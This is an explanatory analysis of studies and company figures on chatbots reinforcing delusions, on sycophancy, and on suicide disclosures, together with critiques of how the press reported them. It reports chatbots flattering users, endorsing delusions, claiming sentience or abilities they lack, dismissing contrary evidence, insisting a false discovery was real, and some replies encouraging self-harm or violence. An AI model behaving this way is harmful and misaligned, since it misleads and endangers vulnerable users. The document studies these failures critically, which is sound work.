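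A more likely explanation is that Claude has only the user's side of the story. Anthropic found that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of reality distortion. The two studies used different samples and definitions, which makes the pattern more convincing. But both used Claude models to judge Claude's replies, so both could have missed the same problems.

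The 38% for spirituality is harder to interpret. It could include users whom Claude encouraged to think of themselves as prophets, but also a user who asked whether seeing 11:11 on the clock was a sign to move to Lisbon and got a warm reply about trusting the universe. A frank answer to that question would cast doubt on the user's spiritual beliefs, which many people would consider rude and outside an assistant's role. A classifier built to flag any lack of frankness may therefore count ordinary tact as sycophancy.

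Anthropic's definition of sycophancy covers much more than delusion reinforcement. In one of its examples, an assistant calls an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". This is bad advice if the user is in debt, but it doesn't confirm a delusion. In another, Claude agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. If the partner really is, the belief is true and Claude hasn't reinforced a delusion. The reply is still sycophantic, because sycophancy depends on whether the evidence in the conversation justifies the reply, and Claude has heard only one account, which is too little to be so certain.

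The study also left out many conversations in which delusions could develop, because it excluded requests for objective information and general opinions. It would not have counted a user who asked only whether his new mathematics was correct, or a woman who asked whether her phone was transmitting her thoughts, unless she also asked what to do about it. The 9% rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often Claude reinforces delusions.

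### The logs of 19 harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their relatives. The researchers collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026. Many came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for such users, and some had already appeared in the news. Excluding logs that showed no evidence of delusions left 19 users and 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

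Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. Others thought they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, or labels for what a message contains. A Gemini model scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes, but 9 for those about suicide, self-harm and violence, and for a few others. The higher cutoff reduces false flags but misses more real cases.

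To test the labels, people read 20 messages per code, half of which Gemini had marked as matches. The table gives the results for some of the main codes. The percentages are averages across the 19 users, so that the longest logs don't dominate. Two users' logs contain nearly half of all the messages.

| Code | Share of that party's messages | Gemini's flags that people upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
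| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot summarizes what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, although a chart caption in the same paper gives more than 70%. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 9% in Anthropic's study, because the two studies define sycophancy very differently. Moore and colleagues include reassurance and any reply that summarizes what the user said to show understanding. Anthropic counted conversations rather than messages, and a long conversation with a single sycophantic reply could have counted.

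The 29.4% figure comes closest to measuring delusion reinforcement. The share of messages endorsing delusional ideas was almost twice as high for chatbots as for users, which suggests that the chatbots did more than passively agree. It doesn't show that they introduced the ideas, though, and chatbot replies are often longer, which gives them more room to include one.

Some individual histories support this. One user, relying on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed the chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they knew the truth. A third began by writing a screenplay, asked the chatbot to play one of the characters, and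 fell in love with it.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may be more likely to prompt them.

### How accurate the labels were

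Gemini's labels matched the majority view of three human readers with a kappa of 0.566. The human readers agreed with each other at 0.613, on a version of kappa for more than two people. The researchers describe this as moderate to substantial agreement. It suggests that many messages were hard for anyone to label, especially for vague codes. On "grand significance", for example, the human readers agreed only slightly more often than chance.

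Gemini's flagging has serious weaknesses that the average doesn't show. Half of the 560 test messages were matches the researchers had selected, and half were random messages from the logs. People upheld only 19 of Gemini's 49 flags on the random messages. In the whole test, they upheld 8 of its 12 flags for users' delusional thinking, but they also found delusional thinking in 2 of the 8 messages it had not flagged. The 15.5% estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and these 20 messages are far too few to correct it.

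Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence toward others. This removed the false positives, but nobody searched the remaining messages for disclosures that Gemini had missed.

Within three messages of a user disclosing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven disclosures, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It did worse with violent thoughts, which it discouraged in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

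The researchers verified the users' disclosures but relied on Gemini's labels for the chatbot's replies. In the test, people agreed with only three of ten flags for encouraging or facilitating self-harm, and the same number for violence. If that rate also applied after disclosures, only about two of the seven responses labeled harmful would actually be harmful. The labels may be more accurate there, since a dangerous reply is easier to recognize when the user has just mentioned suicide. Even two would be serious failures, but these data don't give a reliable failure rate.

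### Allan Brooks's transcript

Steven Adler analyzed a sample of 200 messages that ChatGPT sent to Allan Brooks. More than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025). If Adler chose the messages at random, the margin of error for the 85% would be only about five percentage points.

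The percentages are harder to interpret, because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A tutor might agree with almost everything a good student says about a correct proof. The 85% is alarming because Brooks's discovery was worthless, which Adler knew from the outcome. To find similar cases among ordinary conversations, OpenAI would need to measure agreement and also judge whether the user's claims are plausible.

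These conversations may escalate partly because an assistant that has repeatedly agreed with a user may be more likely to keep agreeing. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). Zeff reports that ChatGPT was still insisting the discovery was real. Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. Anthropic uses a similar effect to make its sycophancy tests harder. It gives a new model part of a conversation in which an older one was sycophantic, and the new model treats the earlier replies as its own. Because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, this makes it less likely to change course.

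### Psychiatric records from Denmark

Some evidence comes from doctors' notes rather than chat logs. Researchers led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, searched the records of 53,974 patients who had used the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They found "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 variant spellings in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from using a chatbot.

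Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, coincidentally the same percentage that OpenAI reported for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure covers almost three years, several kinds of illness, and people already receiving psychiatric care, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

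It also almost certainly undercounts patients with such problems. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so a case could appear only if the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only Claude or Gemini by name. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

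However, some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. A man who believes that the television is sending him messages may come to believe the same of ChatGPT, and his doctor would record a delusion about a chatbot whether or not the chatbot had contributed to his illness. Aarhus University states that the study does not show direct causation. Hamilton Morrin plans to count mentions of chatbots in anonymized records at South London and Maudsley, a mental health service. He also plans to review records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use was linked to their symptoms. These records can show whether symptoms began before or after a patient started using a chatbot, if someone asked.

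### Selected cases and random samples

The people in Moore and colleagues' study came to researchers' attention because something had gone wrong. Their logs are valuable because they are long enough to show how a conversation about physics or a screenplay turned into a delusion. But the number of logs can't show how common this is. The researchers could have found the same 19 people whether 500 or 500,000 others had been through something similar, because the number of participants depended on who heard about the study, had kept their logs and was willing to share them. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

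People who volunteer for such a study also probably differ from those who don't, because they or a relative have concluded that the chatbot did harm. In the Claude study, most users who had acted on false beliefs showed no sign of recognizing any harm. People who are still convinced of their discovery are unlikely to join a support group for former believers.

Selecting cases by their outcome also leaves out everyone who received the same flattery and was fine. Suppose a chatbot tells a retired engineer that his theory of prime numbers will make history, but his daughter laughs when he mentions it at dinner, and he forgets about it. We can't tell from the logs of harmed users whether there are 10,000 people like him for every Allan Brooks, in which case this kind of flattery rarely leads to a crisis, or only ten, in which case it is extremely dangerous.

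Moore and colleagues could learn more by applying their codes to equally long conversations from people who report no harm. If chatbots also praised or reassured those users in 65% of messages, praise alone would be a poor warning sign. The researchers say their codes describe what happened to the participants and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

A random sample can provide a rate because its total is known, but it usually includes only a small part of each person's history. For example, a user in the Claude sample might write that a former employer is having them followed. They may have believed this for years, or only since Claude agreed with them yesterday, and the classifier rates the conversation without the earlier history that would show which.

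Sampling one conversation per person can also make reinforcement seem rarer than it is. Moore and colleagues' participants had about 250 conversations each on average, and half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. Suppose ten of a user's 250 conversations contain clear delusion reinforcement. A study that picks one of the 250 at random has a 4% chance of finding it. If one user in 1,000 had such a history and no other user had any reinforcement, about one in 25,000 sampled conversations would contain it.

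## Comparing the figures across companies, over time and with the population

OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential measure different things, although the numbers are close. OpenAI counted users over a week, while Anthropic counted conversations. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in what users wrote, whereas Anthropic's rating depends mainly on what Claude replied. If a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and the assistant gently disagrees, the case belongs in OpenAI's figure but not in Anthropic's. If the assistant congratulates a healthy user on overturning modern physics, the case might belong only in Anthropic's.

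### From conversations to users

We need to know how conversations are spread among people to convert a share of conversations into a share of users. If one million users held an average of ten conversations each in a week, 7,600 of the ten million conversations would be severe at Anthropic's rate. If everyone held exactly ten and the severe ones fell at random, about 0.76% of users would have at least one (1 − 0.99924^10). If each affected user had ten severe conversations, the share would be only 0.076%. If a few people talked to the assistant all day and had 100 severe conversations each, it would be 0.0076%.

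The same rate per conversation could therefore mean shares of users that differ by a factor of a hundred. Severe conversations are probably concentrated to some extent among certain users, as emotional use of ChatGPT is. But Anthropic hasn't published the number of severe conversations per user, so nobody outside the company can say where Claude's share falls in this range.

The two companies' categories overlap most on emotional attachment. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe attachment in about 4,150 conversations, or 0.28% of their sample, and OpenAI found potentially heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users. Under the same three assumptions, the Claude figure could mean 2.7%, 0.28% or 0.03% of users. Claude's users could therefore be much more or much less attached to their assistant than ChatGPT's users.

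Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating guidelines so that other developers could run the same measurement. If they did, the figures would share definitions and units, but the companies' users would still differ. A company whose product attracts mostly lonely people would probably report higher rates even if its assistant replied exactly as Claude does. To compare the assistants themselves, researchers would need to test them on the same conversations.

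### What other companies have published

Microsoft's nearest figure is for a much broader subject. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot assistant from January 2026. It assigned 3.9% of them to "emotional wellbeing", a category that covers coping strategies and stress management. The study has no category for crises, suicide or psychosis.

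About 0.5% of the Copilot health conversations were in "support for current emotional challenges", a group within emotional wellbeing. This group could include emergencies, but also people who have had a bad week. Only 72% of the emotional wellbeing conversations were clearly about the user; in others, a parent might have asked how to help an anxious child, for example. The 0.5% figure would be much smaller as a share of everything people ask Copilot.

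Google does not appear to have published a comparable rate for its Gemini assistant. According to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Gemini will direct users to a hotline when a conversation indicates a possible crisis related to suicide or self-harm. Anthropic has a similar system on Claude.ai, where a classifier triggers a banner with details of crisis services. Either company could report how often these messages appear, but this would not be a count of suicidal users, because Anthropic's classifier also deliberately flags fiction about suicide. It is less clear whether Meta, Character.AI or xAI have released any such figures.

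Even if every company published a rate, differences in definition could affect the rates more than differences between the products. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. They found that 0.21% of conversations met the narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% met the broad one, which required only that mental health came up, even in passing. This 23-fold difference is far larger than most gaps between companies' published figures.

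Error rates also matter for the 4.90% estimate. In a test on 370 conversations labeled by people, the classifier had a specificity of 95%. If that held for the whole collection, the classifier would wrongly flag about 5% of unrelated conversations, enough to account for the entire 4.90%. However, the published error rates imply that it flagged nearly 14% of the test conversations, compared with 4.90% of the full collection. Either the test sample was unusual or the test used a different definition, so the 95% may not apply to the full collection. McBain and colleagues' confidence interval, 4.84% to 4.95%, reflects only sampling error.

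The time of year could also affect comparisons. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that New Year's resolutions may have influenced their January data. The Claude sample comes from a week in mid-December, when people might be worrying about exams or Christmas with relatives.

### From a week to a year

As with psychosis and mania, the yearly figure for suicidal planning depends on how often the same people are flagged. OpenAI's weekly 0.15% would still be 0.15% over a year if the same people were flagged every week, but about 7.5% if each week's 0.15% were a separate random sample of users (1 − 0.9985^52).

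For a fixed group of users who are active all year, the yearly share depends on how many weeks the average affected person is flagged:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share / average number of flagged weeks per affected person

If each flagged person were flagged in five weeks of the year, the yearly share would be about 1.6%. The number of people flagged at least once in a year would also depend on how many start or stop using ChatGPT.

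A weekly count over-represents people with long-lasting problems. Suppose 100 people each disclose a suicide plan in just one week, spread evenly over the year, and two others disclose one every week. An average week would include about two of the 100 and both of the others. Those two long-term cases would make up half of the weekly count but only 2% of everyone affected that year. A developer that designed its response around the people it sees in a typical week could easily give too little thought to those who mention a plan only once.

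False positives can accumulate faster than true cases. Suppose 0.10% of users are at risk each week, for ten weeks each, and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.05% at random each week. A third of the users flagged in any week would be errors. Over a year, the true cases would total about 0.5% of users and the random errors 2.6%, so more than four in five people flagged during the year would be there by mistake. Adding up weekly flags is therefore a poor way to estimate a yearly figure unless the classifier is extremely precise.

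### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI's claims of progress concern the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and say nothing about whether fewer users are in crisis. The company reported three kinds of evidence for the October 2025 update, with different baselines:

| Problem | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, compared with August GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Desired replies in automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
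|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show the largest improvements. In the mental health test, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Some of this drop may be due to OpenAI's choice of difficult test cases. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different, random 10% of conversations. On a test made up of the first model's recorded failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show how large this effect was. It is probably smaller in the suicide test, where the older model already scored 77% and undesired replies fell by 61%, close to the estimate for live traffic.

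The live estimates are more relevant to users, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall. If 10% of the 9 million weekly messages about suicide had received an undesired reply, a 65% fall would reduce the number from 900,000 to 315,000. If the starting rate had been 1%, the number would fall from 90,000 to 31,500. OpenAI also counts any reply that does not *fully* comply with its taxonomy as undesired, so one that omits a helpline could count along with one that encourages a delusion. The most dangerous replies might have fallen by more or less than 65%.

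At the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the new model may not account for all of the fall measured in live traffic. This matters more to a developer deciding which measure to copy than to a user who received a better reply.

The clinicians found smaller improvements, with 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies, even though they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. Combining the 65% fall in live traffic with the fall of over 25% that OpenAI had reported in August would give a total reduction from GPT-4o of at least 74%.

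These numbers don't contradict each other, because the clinicians rated deliberately difficult conversations and the August figure may have used another definition. Part of the gap may also arise because OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach the model and to score it. A model can learn to satisfy the written guide, for instance by always naming a hotline, without improving as much in the judgment of a psychiatrist who reads the whole exchange. The clinicians were not completely independent of this process, since members of the same network had written ideal replies and advised OpenAI.

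Some outside evidence supports an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes later research in which chatbots had become better at identifying suicide risk. ChatGPT's replies probably did get better in late 2025, but how much they improved in ordinary use is uncertain.

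OpenAI's later claims come only from tests. In May 2026 it reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% in those about harming other people. It did not give the underlying scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% safe responses or from 20% to 30%, and the latter would still leave most responses unsafe.

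### Did Claude's replies improve?

The same model can score very differently depending on the test. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2% and 56%. If Anthropic had published only the single-message results, readers would have seen a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the two models and missed the 30-point gap in longer conversations.

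Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations about mental health struggles that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. But in a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic attributes the difference to training Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive. Anthropic did not specifically choose conversations with bad replies for the sycophancy test, so some may have contained little to correct.

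In simulated conversations between two AI models, Anthropic found that its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for encouraging users' delusions. Those models produced about 97% of the replies in Sharma and colleagues' sample, which still contained over 1,100 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. Models that do well in tests can still produce bad conversations when a product has so many users. No equivalent random sample exists from the period of Opus 4.1, so it is unknown whether the rate in real conversations had fallen.

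Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. To train Opus 4.7, the researchers studied how users put pressure on Claude, for example by criticizing its first answer or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They created artificial conversations with these patterns, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to judge which reply better followed Anthropic's principles.

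The halving comes from a stress test on conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic, so it doesn't mean the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell to 12.5%. Sycophancy also fell in other areas of life, which the new training data did not target. The effect of the data may have extended to those areas, or some other change between the models may have caused the drop. Anthropic says it can't tell which without a comparison model. It could train two otherwise identical versions, one with the new data and one without, although this would be expensive for a large model.

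### Are disempowering conversations becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to measure earlier years. Instead, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They applied the same classifiers to a sample of over 500,000 of these conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

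The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common. Signs of actualized disempowerment increased in the summer, then fell toward the end of the year.

The sharp rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but this is weak evidence that the models caused it, because a release changes the assistant in a day and the rise took several months. The release could still have contributed gradually, for instance if the new models attracted people who wanted to talk about their lives and who kept coming back.

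Rated conversations shifted toward high-risk areas such as relationships, which explains some of the trend. It can't explain all of it, because disempowerment potential also rose within those areas. Sharma and colleagues consider it unlikely that people's lives simply became harder during the year. They think users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

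If the last explanation is right, the share could rise even if conversations with disempowerment potential were no more common. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 700 where they complain about mistakes such as broken code and 50 with disempowerment potential. A year later the model writes much better code, and the complaints fall to 200. If the other ratings stay the same, the 50 conversations with disempowerment potential make up 10% of the total instead of 5%.

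Voluntary ratings are also a skewed sample because most people never click on either thumb, and those who do are often unusually pleased or annoyed. If 1% of all conversations had disempowerment potential and users were five times as likely to rate them as other conversations, they would make up almost 5% of rated conversations. A larger sample would have the same bias. A trend in the ratings is informative only if users' reasons for clicking stay roughly the same, and they probably don't when the product changes every few months.

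Users gave above-average approval to conversations with all three kinds of disempowerment potential, not just reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across all subjects, so the gap probably doesn't arise just because coding conversations fail visibly and lower the average. This makes it more likely that people enjoy the replies themselves, at least at first. However, a rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who liked a flattering reply about his poems might have liked honest advice even more.

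OpenAI has published no equivalent trend and no baseline from before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If it still has enough old conversations, it could run its current classifier on them, which would at least rule out changes in the classifier as an explanation for any trend.

### Comparison with the general population

Population surveys and classifiers measure different things. In the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the main US government survey on the subject, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. About 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide that year, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. That is roughly one death for every 260 adults who had seriously thought about suicide.

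OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week, so it cannot be compared directly with these annual figures. Suppose that ChatGPT's users make suicide plans at the American rate of 1.4% a year. If each person who made a plan were in danger for four weeks, about 0.11% of users would be in danger in an average week, which is less than OpenAI's figure. If the danger lasted 20 weeks, the share would be 0.54%, more than three times OpenAI's figure. The American rate may also not apply to ChatGPT's users, most of whom live outside the United States.

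Many people who have suicidal thoughts never mention them to a chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. Adults recruited online to try Sona, a mental health chatbot, first answered a questionnaire that asked whether they had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Of 650 people, 133 (20.5%) said yes. Over the next 30 days, a classifier run on every conversation with Sona produced only 50 alerts for suicidal thoughts.

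Even if each of those alerts came from a different person, the questionnaire identified more than two and a half times as many people as the conversations did. Some participants may have felt better after the first day, and the classifier may have missed others. Participants also knew that a clinician would phone them if they reported symptoms that raised safety concerns, which could have discouraged some from confiding in the chatbot. The share of people with such thoughts who write about them could be much smaller on ChatGPT, which most people use for other purposes.

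The 20.5% is a poor guide to the rate among the public. Glasner and colleagues limited this part of the study to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because they wanted enough disclosures to test their system. In an earlier group without that requirement, 13% answered yes. Similarly, an assistant that attracts distressed people will have a high rate of crisis disclosures even if nothing it says adds to their distress.

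Comparisons for psychosis and mania are harder still. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia and about one in 200 has bipolar disorder, the condition in which mania occurs. Together, that is around 0.8% of people, more than ten times OpenAI's 0.07%. But these are people living with a diagnosis, and most are not in an acute episode in any given week. If a tenth of them were, the rate would be 0.08%, but its closeness to OpenAI's figure would mean little, because not all of them would use ChatGPT during an episode or reveal it if they did. Psychosis can also have other causes, such as drugs or severe depression, and OpenAI counted possible signs, which may turn out to be something else.

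How people use chatbots is also changing. *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025) reports that about one in eight American adolescents and young adults turns to chatbots for mental health advice, and that this is most common among those aged 18 to 21. If that share doubled, crisis disclosures would probably rise a great deal, even with no increase in distress among young people.

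### Can the figures show whether chatbots cause or prevent crises?

A high rate of crisis disclosures could mean that a chatbot makes people ill, or that ill people find it easy to talk to. A low rate is just as ambiguous. A user might never mention a crisis again because the chatbot persuaded them to see a doctor, or because it responded so coldly that they gave up, and these cases would look the same in a weekly count.

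Individual deaths cannot show whether ChatGPT affects the risk of suicide, because so many people use it. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, as Glasner and colleagues note. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were about a tenth of the world's population. At the average worldwide rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,300 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of these people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died.

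That calculation does not rule out that ChatGPT causes some suicides. If it increased suicides among its users by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the change in national statistics. A 1% reduction would prevent about 700 deaths a year, but journalists could not identify the people who were saved.

The effect also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, professionals or websites. Others told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional. A mediocre reply might be harmful if it replaces a call to a good therapist but helpful if the person would otherwise have been alone, and transcripts rarely show which was the case.

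A randomized trial could answer part of this question. Developers should not give some users dangerous replies, but they often release new safeguards gradually and could choose at random who receives them first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in a weekly rate of 0.15%, a trial would need about one million users in each group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Detecting a 10% fall in suicide deaths would take about 17 million people in each group for a year, assuming the worldwide average suicide rate.

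Fewer disclosures would be a bad measure of success in such a trial, since a safeguard might lead users to stop talking about suicide. Researchers would need to measure outcomes outside the conversation, for example through follow-up questionnaires or, with consent, hospital records. Even then, the trial would measure only the effect of the safeguard, not of having a chatbot at all.

To study the effect of using a chatbot, researchers could offer a free subscription to a random half of a group of people who don't yet use one, then follow everyone for several months. Comparing the two halves as assigned would avoid the main problem in observational studies, that lonely or ill people may choose to use chatbots more. The difference would understate the effect of actual use, because some people would ignore the offer and some in the other half would start using a chatbot anyway. Psychosis is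 so rare that a few thousand participants would probably have only a handful of new cases, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

For such rare outcomes, researchers could start with people who have been hospitalized and compare their chatbot use in the week before admission with their use in earlier weeks. Because each person is compared with themselves, lasting differences such as family history or personality cannot explain the result. But a person who is becoming manic sleeps less and may spend the extra hours talking to a chatbot, so heavy use just before admission could be an early symptom instead of a cause. To tell the difference, researchers would need good records of when the sleeplessness began.

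## How the figures were received

OpenAI published its estimates on Monday, October 27, 2025, in a post that called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". The same day, in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, Zeff (2025) multiplied the 0.15% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. Other news outlets soon ran similar headlines. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* also called the share "a tiny fraction of the overall user base". The television station KTNV instead reported on the improved model and OpenAI's point that such conversations are rare.

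"Extremely rare" and "over a million" both describe the same estimate accurately. A share of 0.15% is about one user in 670, so if 670 pupils at a school were typical ChatGPT users, about one would show such signs in a given week. A government deciding how many crisis counselors to hire would care more about the total. But totals make large companies look worse than small ones. If 1% of a chatbot's one million users disclosed suicidal plans, the total would be only 10,000 people, but the rate would be nearly seven times ChatGPT's.

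OpenAI called such conversations "extremely" rare but gave no rate for them. It put messages about suicide at 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and the share of users at three times that, about one in 670. Whether one in 670 is extremely rare is a matter of judgment. The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000.

The headlines were less accurate about what the million people had done. OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many more than 1.2 million people probably "talk to ChatGPT about suicide" in some way, including a man whose brother has died and a student writing an essay on *Hamlet*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* is broader still, since distress could include anyone who wrote to ChatGPT after a bad day. heise online's *ChatGPT* was too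 narrow, reporting that "millions" speak with ChatGPT about suicidal plans each week.

The estimate of 1.2 million probably doesn't conflict with a much lower number given earlier by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reported in September 2025 that thousands of people may discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, and gave Altman's estimate as up to 1,500. But Altman was probably estimating deaths, because about that many ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week at the worldwide average rate.

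### Mistakes in the coverage

The most misleading claim was about how often ChatGPT refers people to helplines. According to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines but admits that "this doesn't happen 9% of the time". A reader who applied that rate to 1.2 million people would conclude that ChatGPT fails to mention a helpline to 108,000 suicidal users a week.

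The 9% figure comes from an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which OpenAI's new model scored 91%. OpenAI did not admit that 9% of suicidal users receive no referral. As it warned, error rates on such tests do not represent error rates in ordinary use. The test also scored more than referrals, so a reply could include a helpline number and still fail if it agreed with the user that their family would be better off without them. The share of suicidal users who receive no referral in ordinary use could therefore be well above or below 9%, and OpenAI has not published it.

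Other reports mixed up OpenAI's categories. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) and Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* both included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both then gave 0.15% as the share of users with signs of suicidal planning, which is impossible if the 0.07% includes everyone with suicidal thoughts. Anyone who read only the opening would have thought that about 560,000 people showed any of these signs, less than half the number in the suicide group alone.

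Arise News also told readers that ChatGPT moves sensitive conversations to safer models "in new windows, ensuring human intervention is prompted when needed". OpenAI's post describes the move to safer models but doesn't mention human intervention. The phrase "in new windows" probably comes from a link in the post labelled "opens in a new window". The claim about human intervention is the more serious error because it could lead a frightened relative to assume that someone at OpenAI was already watching the conversation.

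A month later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of users with signs of a serious mental health emergency at roughly three million. This figure appears to be the sum of OpenAI's three groups, which overlap. The article also counts emotional reliance as an emergency, although OpenAI lists emotional reliance and emergencies separately.

The layout of OpenAI's post made some of these errors easy to make. Its section on suicide gives seven percentages in five bullet points, covering users, messages, replies in live traffic, clinicians' ratings and two automated tests, so a reporter on a deadline could attach one of them to the wrong group.

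### Clinicians and commentators

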